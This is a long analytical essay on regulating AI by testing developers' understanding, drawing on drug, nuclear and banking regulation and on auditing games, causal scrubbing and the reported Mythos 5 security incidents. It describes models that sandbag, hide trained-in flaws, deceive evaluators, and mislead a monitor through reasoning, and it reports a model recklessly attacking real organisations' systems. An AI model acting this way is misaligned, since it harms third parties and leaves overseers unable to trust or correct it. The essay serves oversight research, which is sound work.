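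The German study also gives an AI regulator a reason to look beyond what a company submits. The banks were more honest in setting interest rates than in estimating risk, because a wrong interest rate would have cost them money. If Larch's maker told the regulator that Larch was safe to run unsupervised on a hospital's network, an examiner could ask whether the company lets Larch run unsupervised on the company's own network.

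## How medicine and nuclear regulators treat gaps in understanding

A bank that passes the attribution test avoids having to hold extra capital, so bank regulators already reward understanding in a small way. Drug and nuclear regulators do so more explicitly. A drug manufacturer that can explain its production process may adjust it without asking permission, and a nuclear operator that can model an accident realistically may be able to run its reactor at higher power. Regulators also approve medicines whose effects nobody can explain, but they ask for other protections.

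### Drug factories that can change their own settings

Drug companies have traditionally made medicines in batches, following a fixed recipe, and tested samples of each batch in a laboratory. A recipe might tell operators to blend a powder for ten minutes, even if a coarser shipment of the same ingredient needed twelve. Companies often had to apply to the regulator to change a recipe, so they tended not to.

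The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to loosen this arrangement with guidance on "process analytical technology", which mainly means measuring materials during production as well as afterwards. Under FDA's *PAT* (2004), a process counts as well understood when the company has identified and explained every critical source of variation, the process manages that variation, and the company can reliably predict the product's quality across the full range of materials and conditions it plans to use. ASTM, a standards body, was still using a very similar definition in 2023.

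The FDA treats the ability to predict as a sign of deep understanding, and says a good production record alone "may be insufficient to gauge or communicate process understanding". A factory might have made a thousand good batches only because its supplier never changed. Where the risk is high enough, the company may also have to explain why a sensor reading correlates with good quality, since the correlation so far could be a coincidence.

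Companies that meet this standard can get lighter control of later changes, in some cases without having to submit an application. The FDA also said it would not normally inspect data from research on processes it had already accepted, to try to keep companies from avoiding such research for fear of the results. For example, a new sensor on an old production line might reveal a worrying trend. An AI developer that searches its model for signs of deception has a similar reason to worry about what it might find.

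The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which European, Japanese and American regulators agree guidelines with industry, made the bargain more specific. Under ICH's *Pharmaceutical Development* (2009), a company can propose a "design space", the combinations of materials and settings that it has shown to give good quality. Once the regulator approves the space, moving within it does not count as a change, but moving outside it normally requires a new application. Regulators are supposed to judge the company's submission by how much it has learned rather than by how much data it has sent.

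ICH gives the example of a tablet that should release more than 80% of its drug in a laboratory test. The result depends on two settings in granulation, the step that turns powder into larger grains. When the first setting is 46, the second can range from 0 to 1.5. When the second is 0.8, the first can range from 43 to 54. The company may instead propose a simpler rule, with the first setting between 44 and 53 and the second between 0 and 1.1. Operators would find that rule easier to follow, but it would exclude some combinations that also meet the target, such as 46 and 1.4.

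A company cannot find these boundaries by varying one setting at a time. ICH illustrates this with a drying process in which moisture and temperature jointly affect the amount of an impurity. To put invented numbers on it, let *m* be the powder's moisture in percentage points above 15%, and *t* the temperature in degrees above 60°C. The impurity, in per cent, is

0.2 + 0.02*m* + 0.01*t* + 0.001*mt*

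and the limit is 1%. Powder with 30% moisture dried at 60°C has 0.5% impurity, and powder with 15% moisture dried at 100°C has 0.6%, so both pass. But the wetter powder dried at 100°C has 1.5%. The last term causes the failure, and it was zero in both of the earlier tests. A company that knew the formula could safely dry the wetter powder at up to 80°C. Evaluators who test Larch in many languages, and then separately in long conversations, could likewise miss a failure that needs both.

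Companies have adopted the methods much more readily than the bargain. *Implementation of Established Conditions and Use of Quality by Design Principles* (Nakayama, Yamauchi et al., 2025) reports that more than 70% of new drugs approved in Japan since 2021 used elements of "quality by design", the approach ICH recommends. But *Impact of Quality by Design Development on the Review Period* found that only 2% of the new drugs approved there from 2009 to 2018 had a design space. Quality by design seems to be less common in Europe, where relatively few of 1,780 products approved between 2009 and 2023 used or described it, according to a review reported by European Pharmaceutical Review.

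Many companies doubt that they will get the promised flexibility. *Current Approaches to Design Space Development and Regulatory Applications for Drug Products* (2024) surveyed drug companies and received 14 replies, mostly from large ones. The respondents valued what they had learned about their processes but had not gained all the flexibility they expected. A later ICH guideline also allows a company that understands its process better to have fewer binding conditions and lighter reporting of changes. Nakayama and colleagues found that only 4 of 21 companies had used it in new applications in the United States, and 1 of 20 in Europe, where it still lacked a legal basis. The most common reason for not using it was that nobody required it, but some companies feared delay or saw no clear benefit.

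Regulators can also add requirements later. When a draft guideline suggested that companies might explain how they would manage movements within a design space, ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, objected that such movements were supposed to need no regulatory action.

### What a better reactor calculation was worth

If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the cooling water escapes. The fuel keeps producing heat even after the chain reaction stops, so emergency pumps must flood the core before the metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, overheat. Nobody can test this by breaking a pipe in a working power station. Since 1974, US rules have therefore required operators to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,200°F, or about 1,200°C.

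British operators argue for their reactors' safety in a safety case, but American rules prescribed much of the calculation for loss-of-coolant accidents in an annex called Appendix K. Engineers did not understand these accidents well in 1974, so regulators compensated by requiring pessimistic assumptions.

Researchers then spent years finding out how pessimistic these were. An NRC staff paper, reviewed by Minners (1985) in *Proposed Revision to the ECCS Rule and Draft Regulatory Guide*, estimated that governments and industry had spent more than $1.5 billion on the problem since the rule was written. In simulated accidents at the LOFT test reactor, temperatures were more than 600°F lower than Appendix K methods predicted. The required formula overestimated heat from radioactive decay by more than 20% early in an accident.

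In September 1988 the NRC gave operators a second option (Federal Register, 1988). An operator could use a realistic model if it justified the model, compared the model's results with relevant experiments, and estimated the uncertainty in the method and inputs. It then had to show a high probability that the reactor would stay within the limits, which were unchanged. The NRC considered the 95th percentile high enough, meaning that the true temperature should have at most a 5% chance of exceeding the calculated one.

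For example, an operator's best estimate of the peak temperature might be 1,700°F. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200°F, the 95th percentile is 1,700 + 1.645 × 200, or about 2,030°F, and the reactor passes. If the standard deviation is 350°F, the 95th percentile is about 2,280°F and the reactor fails, although the best estimate is the same. The operator can therefore increase the margin below the limit just by running better experiments.

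The NRC expected some plants to use that room to raise their power by about 5%, which would save between $18 million and $127 million per plant in replacement electricity. Other plants could save several million dollars a year on fuel and operations. Operators could also rearrange the fuel so that fewer neutrons struck the reactor vessel, which would make the vessel less likely to crack if cold water suddenly reached it. Operators who did not need these benefits could keep using Appendix K.

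The NRC also required operators to report errors in their models, even when the errors cancelled out. If one correction raises the calculated temperature by 40°F and another lowers it by 40°F, the result is unchanged, but the operator must add the sizes of the two corrections. The total of 80°F is above the 50°F threshold, so the operator has 30 days to report. Some companies wanted to report only errors that had made a reactor look safer than it was. The NRC refused because a large error in either direction casts doubt on the whole model.

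The research also showed that the Dougall-Rohsenow formula, which Appendix K had allowed as a cautious method, in some conditions overestimated how quickly water would carry heat away. The NRC removed the formula from the list of acceptable methods but let operators keep it in already approved models, because the other assumptions left a large safety margin. Operators had to stop using it in those conditions once changes to a model lowered the calculated temperature by 50°F or more. Without the experiments, the NRC could not have known that this part of its rule was unsafe or that the rest made up for it.

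Judging realistic models took more skill than checking whether an operator had followed Appendix K. Minners, who ran an NRC safety branch and generally supported the change, called the draft rule's treatment of uncertainty "a fatal flaw". The draft did not specify how cautious the calculations had to be, so he expected staff to review them "ad hoc". The final rule still let operators choose their methods, but the NRC published guidance and developed its own way of estimating uncertainty, partly to check the operators' estimates. The NRC expected each general model to take about one staff-year to review. An AI regulator that wanted to check a developer's predictions independently would need similar expertise.

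One member of the public told the NRC that large safety margins did no harm and that the change was only about saving money. The NRC replied that margins exist to cover uncertainty and can shrink when the uncertainty does. This is a good argument when someone has measured the uncertainty, as researchers had by 1988. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a much wider overhaul of reactor licensing to remove "unnecessary conservatism". The overhaul includes 17 measures, according to Power Magazine. Decades of operating experience may justify many of them for existing reactors, but new designs have much less operating experience.

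### Medicines that nobody can explain

The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still do not know exactly how it works. American law requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations" showing that a medicine is effective, along with evidence that it is safe for its stated use. It doesn't require an explanation of how the medicine works, but if nobody knows, the company must say so in the prescribing information.

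Randomised trials let researchers show that a medicine helps without having a theory of the disease. Researchers assign patients by chance to receive either the medicine or a comparison, such as a placebo, so the two groups tend to be alike in age, genes, diet and everything else that affects recovery, including factors nobody has thought of. If 400 of 1,000 patients recover with the medicine and 300 of 1,000 without it, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 14. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for that difference, so the researchers can conclude that the medicine helped.

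A clinical trial's result applies to patients like those in the trial who take a similar dose. The regulator therefore approves a medicine for a stated condition and dose, and may exclude groups such as pregnant women. Lithium's toxic dose is close to its effective one, so doctors regularly measure the level in a patient's blood. They can keep that level within a safe range without knowing what lithium does in the brain.

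Companies also test a medicine in stages. They usually begin with animals, then give it to a few dozen volunteers, several hundred patients, and finally perhaps a few thousand. For medicines that people take for years, international guidance suggests treating about 1,500 people before approval, including 100 for at least a year. By the rule of three, if none of those 100 has a particular injury, its rate over a year could still be about 3%.

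Regulators often approve medicines with less safety testing than recommended. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, studied medicines approved in the European Union from 2011 to 2023. Among those meant for long-term use, 46% had been tested on fewer patients than recommended, up from 20% in the previous decade. Only one medicine was withdrawn for safety reasons during the period, which is somewhat reassuring, although some harms take years to appear.

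Surveillance after approval is meant to catch what the trials missed. Doctors and companies report suspected side effects, and the regulator can add warnings, restrict a medicine or withdraw it. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its American approval, when a long trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Millions of people had already taken it. Scientists knew which enzyme Vioxx blocked, and some had suspected a danger to the heart, but controlled trials were needed to show how serious the danger was.

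### Which of these bargains could work for AI

Each of these arrangements depends on facts about the product that may not hold for an AI model.

| Product | Do conditions of use stay the same? | Is the harm local and reversible? | Can the product respond to being tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet production | Mostly, because the factory controls them | Often, because the company can hold back or recall a batch | No |
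| Reactor cooling | Mostly, because the plant's design is fixed | No | No |
| A medicine | Mostly, though doctors may prescribe it for other uses | It mainly affects the patient, but can be permanent | No, though patients and doctors can |
| Larch | No, unless the company restricts them | It depends on the use | Possibly |

A tablet factory can measure its main inputs, and small changes in them usually have small effects, so engineers can test some combinations and infer the results between them. Larch accepts any text, and nobody knows which features of that text matter most, so its maker cannot set the boundaries of a tested range as confidently. The maker could still narrow the conditions of use by offering a fixed version of Larch for one task, without extra tools. A drug company that altered its molecule would generally need new evidence, and an update to Larch could change its behaviour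 as much as such an alteration could change a drug's.

Drug trials are acceptable partly because volunteers agree to the risk and doctors can stop the treatment. If Larch breaks into a company's network, that company may never have agreed to the risk. Larch's maker could withdraw it while it ran only on the maker's own servers, but could not recall copies that other people had downloaded. Staged release limits the damage only if the first failures are small.

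The worst harms from AI may be more like a reactor accident, in that regulators cannot wait for one to happen before acting. But nuclear engineers knew most of the relevant physics, could build test reactors, and agreed on a maximum cladding temperature. AI researchers have no comparable measurement of how close Larch is to causing a catastrophe. A regulator could still begin with pessimistic assumptions, as the NRC did, and assume that Larch would misuse any password it could reach. The Dougall–Rohsenow formula shows, however, that an assumption can seem pessimistic without being so.

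Nuclear fuel and medicines don't behave differently because they are being tested. But patients and doctors know when they are in a trial, and their expectations can affect the results, so researchers often conceal who is receiving the medicine. Evaluators could similarly try to conceal tests from Larch, but recent models often suspect that they are being tested.

For some uses, a regulator could reasonably judge Larch much as it judges a medicine. If a hospital wanted Larch to draft appointment letters, it could randomly assign some letters to Larch and others to staff, have people check them all, and compare the errors. If Larch made fewer mistakes, the hospital could use it without knowing why, and could stop the same day if problems appeared. But if the hospital wanted Larch to run its network unsupervised, a trial of a few months would provide little evidence of how Larch would handle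 a rare attack that could shut down every ward at once.

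## Ways to test whether a developer understands its model

Where a trial cannot show how Larch would behave, a regulator might ask whether its developer understands it well enough to predict this. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a safety test of whether developers understand "what sort of model they got and why they got it", to be used alongside tests of what models do. He did not know how to run such a test and called this a critical open problem. Researchers have since tried parts of several candidate tests, with mixed results.

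### Why test the developer as well as the model

Hubinger worried about a model that tries to deceive its evaluators. Such a model would be hard to catch because it would be capable and might recognise their tests. A developer might find it easier to train a model that never becomes deceptive than to detect one that is, and could then defend its reasons for thinking the training had worked. Hubinger also feared that if passing behavioural tests came to mean "safe", companies would have little reason to work on deception that the tests could not detect.

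In a follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Hubinger separates what a model can do from what it would choose to do. To test an ability, evaluators can first train the model on the task. If the model was hiding the ability, training should bring it out, unless the model can interfere with its own training, which Hubinger thinks would be difficult. This method does not work for choices, because once evaluators have trained Larch to attack a network, they can no longer find out whether it would have done so without that training.

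Ordinary tests of a model's choices fail if the model can tell them from real use, and a cautious model has an advantage because it can wait for a signal that evaluators cannot fake. In an example that Hubinger takes from the researcher Paul Christiano, a model misbehaves only when it sees the two prime factors of one particular 617-digit number. The model can check the factors with a single multiplication, but evaluators who cannot work them out cannot write a test that triggers the bad behaviour.

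Hubinger set two conditions for a workable test of understanding. It should not require any particular method, because methods of studying models change quickly and companies would be less willing to accept a standard tied to one of them. It should also require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, so the requirements should rise as models become more capable. Larch's maker might have to explain very little if the model could only draft letters, but would have to explain much more if it could run a network unattended for a week.

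The first condition rules out the easiest kind of test, in which a regulator checks whether a company has applied a prescribed set of tools to its model, because that would be another procedural rule.

### Predicting behaviour in advance

In a prediction test, the regulator writes new situations, the company records how it expects Larch to behave in each, and the regulator then runs Larch in them. The regulator can grade the forecasts with the Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy. The score for each situation is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the company gave that Larch would break a rule, and *o* is 1 if Larch broke it and 0 if it did not. The regulator averages the scores, and a lower average is better.

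Suppose Larch breaks a rule in 10 of 100 situations. A forecaster who knew only the overall rate would predict a 10% chance of a violation in every situation and score 0.09. Now suppose the company predicted a 70% chance in twelve situations, and Larch broke the rule in nine of them. For the other 88 it predicted a 2% chance, and Larch broke the rule in one. The company would score about 0.033, or 64% lower. It does better because it knows which situations are dangerous, whereas a bank can pass the Basel backtest just by getting the overall number of bad days right.

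A company can still score well without understanding much. Hubinger pointed out that it could predict Larch's behavior by training a similar model and watching what that model does. The regulator could ban this, or compare the company's score with that of an outsider who had only last year's model to work from. Hubinger's other objection, that success in situations the regulator can stage may not carry over to the ones that matter, is harder to address. Nobody can test a forecast of what Larch would do with a real opportunity to escape human control by staging such an opportunity.

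Hubinger debated this with a supporter of a stricter version, which would require developers to predict the exact probability a model assigns to each possible next word, across a range of prompts, before they could train a larger model. They could use other AI systems to help only if they had already passed the same test on those systems. The supporter expected that nobody could make such precise predictions without learning something about how the network works.

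Hubinger replied with a thought experiment about a very capable model that has its own aim but imitates ordinary text because its trainers reward that. Anyone good at predicting ordinary text would predict this model well until it saw a chance to pursue its aim, and then the forecasts would fail without warning. The supporter gave up the claim that the test would be sufficient on its own, but still wanted it as one test among several. The supporter also suggested asking developers to predict what a model will do after experimenters disable or alter parts of its network, which would require more than knowledge of ordinary text.

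The regulator therefore learns much more from a failed forecast than from a successful one. If Larch's maker cannot forecast routine rule-breaking, it almost certainly does not understand Larch well enough to rule out something worse.

Anthropic has described a training decision that shows how hard such forecasts are. Some early exercises in the training of Claude Mythos 5 were meant to teach the model to stop when it met a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and was not confident that it could predict their later effects. It trained one version with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5.

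By September 2026 Anthropic considered leaving out the exercises a mistake. It no longer thought they had caused much of the laziness, and it believed that omitting them had probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned. Anthropic had built and tested both versions but did not foresee the consequences of choosing between them.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group deliberately trains a flaw into a model, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The organisers then grade the auditors' report by comparing it with the flaw they planted. They couldn't grade an audit of a real model for hidden flaws, because nobody knows what those flaws are.

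Anthropic ran a well-known game of this kind in 2025, with a model trained to seek high scores from its training process by illegitimate means. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered this aim. People cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as auditors. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave the same model to an agent, which tended to fixate on its first ideas but did better when they ran many copies and pooled the findings.

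*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set auditors a harder task, because only some of the models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on certain tests. The organisers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, prepared two models that sandbagged and three that only had harmless odd habits. In the first round, the auditors missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others.

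Sheshadri and colleagues built the largest set so far of models with planted behaviours. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each one into a model in four different ways, producing 56 models, and trained all of them not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The agent succeeded if any guess was right, with no penalty for wrong ones. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the test did not measure how often the agent would report a problem in a normal model.

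| Game | Auditors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 game | Four human teams | Three found the hidden aim |
| The same model | One AI agent | Found it in 13% of attempts |
| The same model | Many AI agents, findings pooled | 42% |
| Taylor and colleagues, first round | One human team, up to 160 hours of work | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second round | The same team, now allowed to train the models | 2 of 5 |
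| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with the best tool | 58.0% |

A team that tossed a coin for each of the five models would have got two or three right on average. The agent in *AuditBench* was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the best of late 2026, so a newer one might do better. But the agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the flawed models. The average success rate was 22.2% for the hardest group, which the researchers had taught the behaviour through sample conversations and then penalised for confessing. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

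These rates help a regulator interpret an audit that finds nothing. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that Larch has a serious hidden flaw. If the company's auditors find 58% of such flaws and never report one that does not exist, a clean audit reduces the chance to 0.2 × 0.42 / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8), or about 10%. If they find only 22%, the chance falls to about 16%. Both figures assume that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones.

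Deliberately planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a planted flaw can leave clear traces in a small part of the network, while one that develops over a long training process may be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues think flaws that a hostile team has worked to conceal may be harder to find.

Hubinger did not think auditing games, in which auditors look for planted flaws, could measure a developer's understanding of a particular model. The games test whether the auditors' tools can tell different models apart, so a team could become very good at them while knowing little about its own model. Auditors also don't need a theory of why a model misbehaves. The best tools in *AuditBench* had a second AI model write many varied prompts, and the auditing agent read the answers.

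A regulator could learn something useful by having someone plant flaws in copies of Larch, mix in a few clean copies, and give them all to the team that signs off Larch's safety. Anthropic has tried something close to this on a lightweight version of its pre-release audit, using three models trained to sabotage its internal work and two ordinary ones. The sabotage was not specially concealed, so the exercise tests whether the audit works in basic cases. If a company's auditors failed even a basic test like this, a regulator would have good reason to disregard their clean report on Larch.

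### Explaining the mechanism inside the model

A company could instead submit an account of which parts of the network produce a behaviour. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, is one way to grade such an account. Testers preserve the activity in the parts the company named and replace the activity everywhere else with activity from unrelated inputs. The account passes if the model still produces the behaviour.

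For example, the company might say that 40 of Larch's 10,000 components recognise a dangerous request and make Larch refuse it. The testers would replace the activity in the other 9,960 and see whether Larch still refused. Hubinger noticed that the company could pass by claiming that all 10,000 components mattered, because the testers would then have nothing to replace and Larch would behave exactly as before. That explanation would be true but useless. The test can show that the named components are sufficient for the behaviour, but not that all of them are necessary.

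Redwood has tried two repairs. One gives a worse grade to explanations that use more of the network. The other lets an opponent switch back on the parts that the company called unimportant, and fails the explanation if the behaviour changes noticeably. The testers still have to choose which inputs to use. Showing that an explanation holds for ordinary requests doesn't show whether it covers a mechanism that operates only in rare situations, and Hubinger thought a safety test had to cover the worst case. Causal scrubbing also fails his condition about methods, since it accepts only one form of explanation.

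Researchers disagree about how far to rely on evidence from tools that examine a model's network. Supporters argue that a model's own account of its behaviour may be wrong or dishonest, and these tools do not depend on that account. In *AuditBench*, an agent that could only chat with one group of models recognised their hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 attempts with a tool that picks out concepts active inside the network, and in 14 with a tool that describes the network's activity in words. Taylor and colleagues also found internal measurements more promising than reading the models' answers.

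Much of the case against relying on internal tools comes from the same two studies. Two tools that only prompted the biased model did slightly better than either internal tool, with 15 successes out of 16. Across all 56 models, none of the internal tools matched the best prompting tools. One internal tool, meant to make models more honest, led some to report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. Taylor and colleagues' auditors got a correct internal warning about one guilty model but also false alarms about innocent ones, and they could not tell which warnings were correct.

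When Anthropic's researchers investigated Mythos 5's attack on real systems, they used two tools to examine the network's activity. One describes the activity in a paragraph but can make things up, and the other gives only scores for single words. The results weakly suggested that the model was sometimes less sure internally than it claimed. The researchers said they trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more, because they had the most experience interpreting those.

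But written reasoning can mislead too. A monitoring system given Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions would have flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning repeatedly described the model's surroundings as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the system flagged about 50%. A regulator should probably use internal evidence to check what Larch says. If the two conflict, somebody has to explain why, but internal evidence is not yet reliable enough to establish on its own that a dangerous mechanism is absent.

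### Removing the training data behind a behaviour

Hubinger later suggested another test, in which outside testers find something the model does, good or bad, and the developer has to get rid of it only by removing training data. Adding data is easier, because a developer can train a model on thousands of examples of the right behaviour without knowing what taught it the wrong one. To remove the behaviour by deleting data, the developer needs some idea of what the model learned from which examples.

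The company would submit a list of the data it planned to delete, retrain the model without it, and show that the behaviour had gone and that little else had changed. It could cheat by deleting far too much. If Larch flattered its users, for example, the company might delete every conversation in which a user sounded pleased, which could work even if nobody knew which conversations were responsible. The regulator could check for this by comparing the result with a model trained after the same amount of randomly chosen data had been removed.

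Cost is a serious obstacle to the literal test, because a developer can barely afford to train a frontier model once. Hubinger agreed that the test was too expensive and hoped somebody would find a cheaper approximation.

Anthropic describes a similar test in its September analysis. Its researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 saved partway through training and continued training it with more of the exercises on respecting limits. They then measured "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model continue its task, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 5.2 for the saved copy, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the copy with extra exercises. Continuing from a saved copy is much cheaper than training from scratch, and a regulator could ask a developer to run the same comparison with training data removed instead of added.

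However, this experiment added training, so it shows that Anthropic can treat the problem without showing that it knows the cause. The company looked for the cause in its training records and did not find a definitive one.

### Explaining failures afterwards

Hubinger thought that if AI improves slowly enough, regulators might only need to require developers to explain each failure after it happens. A company that could say exactly why every previous failure had occurred would have met a high standard, and might well understand enough to prevent a catastrophe. But some failures may leave no chance to investigate, and people can nearly always find a plausible explanation once they know what happened.

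Anthropic's account of its incidents changed in this way. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. According to this account, the models attacked real targets mainly because they believed the targets were part of the exercise.

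Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that account, saying it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its new explanation was that the models had reasoned in a biased way and had been reckless, Mythos 5 most seriously. Anthropic had also found a fourth incident that its first search missed, and had extended the search to about 481 million records without finding another as serious.

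Investigators tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought its targets were simulated. If so, stronger signs that the targets were real should have made it attack less. At one decision point, the investigators inserted such signs into the record and let the model continue. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. Only an unmistakable statement that the system was on the public internet made it abandon its original plan every time, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

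Other experiments also suggest that Mythos 5 carried on partly because it had already started. Separate copies that saw each piece of evidence on its own judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. A reminder of which systems it could touch made it stop in 90% of runs if the reminder came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more steps since.

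The July explanation was partly right, since the model did stop once it had conclusive evidence that its target was real. But it left out what matters most for predicting what the model will do next time. A regulator who accepted the explanation might have been satisfied once the company fixed the internet connection.

A regulator could make a company's explanation of a failure harder to fake by requiring the company to use it to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet. The regulator could also let someone outside the company try to explain the same failure. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to the records and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

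Even the second explanation is incomplete. Many of Anthropic's training exercises take place in simulated settings, so its models may have learned to assume a setting is simulated whenever they are unsure. However, mild forms of biased reasoning did not become more common during training, which suggests training was not directly rewarding them. The company also could not say why Mythos 5 was so much worse than its other models. In a recreated security exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

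The improvement in the newer models is encouraging, but Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning closely while training them, and it attributes the decline to changes it made for other reasons. Its pre-release audits also had not revealed behaviour this serious, because it had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. The investigation shows partial understanding, since the company can now describe the failure in detail, reproduce it and reduce it, but cannot fully explain where it came from.

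### Testing the people who decide

The person who decides whether to release Larch will probably not be one of the researchers who study it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that this person write a Personal Understanding Statement and then take tests to back it up. Barrett and Bloomfield took part in the review of DeepMind's safety case, and their method extends Assurance 2.0, the approach used there.

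Barrett and colleagues argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have produced it otherwise. That evidence is getting weaker because companies are under pressure to decide faster and can have an AI model write documents that look coherent but that nobody understands. An AI model might draft a 300-page safety case for itself overnight, and the manager who signed it might follow every sentence without being able to say which claim was most likely to be false. Barrett and colleagues also consider whether an AI system inside a company could manipulate the safety process, for instance by making the case too complicated for anyone to challenge.

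In the statement, the decision-maker claims to understand four things well enough to make the decision: the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision and what follows if it is wrong, and the reason for considering this decision and not an alternative. A manager might understand the first three perfectly and still be considering the wrong decision. For example, a company that wants faster programmers could compare an AI system with better training or better ordinary software before asking whether the AI system is safe.

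For each of the four, the decision-maker has to show five abilities. The table lists some of the tests that Barrett and colleagues designed for an imaginary robot company.

| Ability | An example of a test | How to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | With the safety case closed, work out how the system could cause harm | The answer matches the case, or the person can defend the differences |
| Explain | Write one page on the risks for a production-line worker | The worker can answer basic questions correctly afterwards |
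| Predict | Say which safety claims would weaken after each of six changes kept secret until the test | At least five answers are correct or well reasoned |
| Challenge | Find the errors that an expert has planted in a plausible analysis | The person finds and explains all of them |
| Revise | Say what evidence would reverse the recommendation | Each condition is concrete and measurable |

The decision-maker does some of these tasks without AI assistance, so that a well-written document can't substitute for knowledge. The officials who accepted the Nimrod safety case during a PowerPoint presentation would have struggled with most of these tasks.

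The decision-maker also keeps a list of what he or she does not understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. One participant in the trial knew what the AI model's internal architecture was for but not how it worked, and judged that only its results mattered. Another did not understand how the team had arrived at its 1-in-10,000 target for the chance of unacceptable harm, and judged that the decision did depend on this. In such cases, the decision-maker must learn more, give good reasons for trusting someone who does understand, or not decide.

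Barrett and colleagues tried the method in a 12-week role-play. Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy played the staff of RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp's chief executive wanted to use a programming agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. The company's threshold for unacceptable damage from faulty code was $10 million, a hundredth of the $1 billion the reviewers had assumed for DeepMind's own safety case.

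The team first asked whether RobotCorp could rely on DeepMind's argument that the model was unable to scheme successfully, and found objections they could not answer. DeepMind had also assumed its own staff would oversee the model, but a customer who buys the model does not get that oversight. The team therefore restricted the agent to product developers and added checks on its code and physical safeguards on the robots. When they compared their work with official guidance on disloyal employees, they noticed dangers they had missed, such as the agent influencing human staff.

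By the end they had also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep spending money on controls and evidence so that somebody could decide about deployment later. They knew enough to make this decision, and getting it wrong would be much less dangerous. Barrett and colleagues consider their main finding to be that checking whether they understood enough led them to redesign both the system and the question.

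The result is promising but limited. The company was fictional, the team included no real executive with a deadline, and the method's developer was there to help. Barrett and colleagues designed tests for all four subjects and all five abilities, though a few parts were unfinished and nobody took the tests. They do not know whether the tests would be practical or would distinguish people who understand from people who do not. The decision-maker or the project team would mark some answers, which no regulator should accept. Writing the statements did make the participants admit to gaps in their knowledge, even though they had built the safety case themselves. One participant worried that a polished argument could make people feel they understood it before they did.

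The method also tests something narrower than Hubinger had in mind. A manager could pass every part while knowing almost nothing about why Larch behaves as it does, if the safety argument relied on controls that would work regardless. That may be reasonable for a programming agent whose code other people check, but it is less so when the argument depends on what Larch is inclined to do.

Understanding is harder to test in large companies, a problem Barrett and colleagues leave open. A chief executive may rely on the head of technology, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Each can have good reasons for trusting the next, and an examiner would have to follow the chain to its end to find out whether anyone understood the risk. One of the questions the team wrote for RobotCorp is what the decision-maker would do if they learned that the technical staff hadn't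 understood it either.

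## What a regulator does when understanding falls short

If any of these tests showed that Larch's maker does not understand the model well enough, the regulator would have to decide what the company may do with it. That decision depends on who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

Suppose outside evaluators spend ten days testing Larch and find nothing alarming. If the evaluators bear the burden of proof, the company can release Larch, because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. If the company bears the burden, it must wait until it can give good reasons to think Larch is safe. The two rules lead to different decisions only when nobody knows whether a model is safe, which is often the case with frontier models.

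### The case for putting the burden on developers

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a regulator list the main kinds of risk and set a maximum probability for each. Developers would have to show that they stayed below these limits, and a lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. It does not specify a period, although 1 in 100,000 per year is a very different limit from 1 in 100,000 per model.

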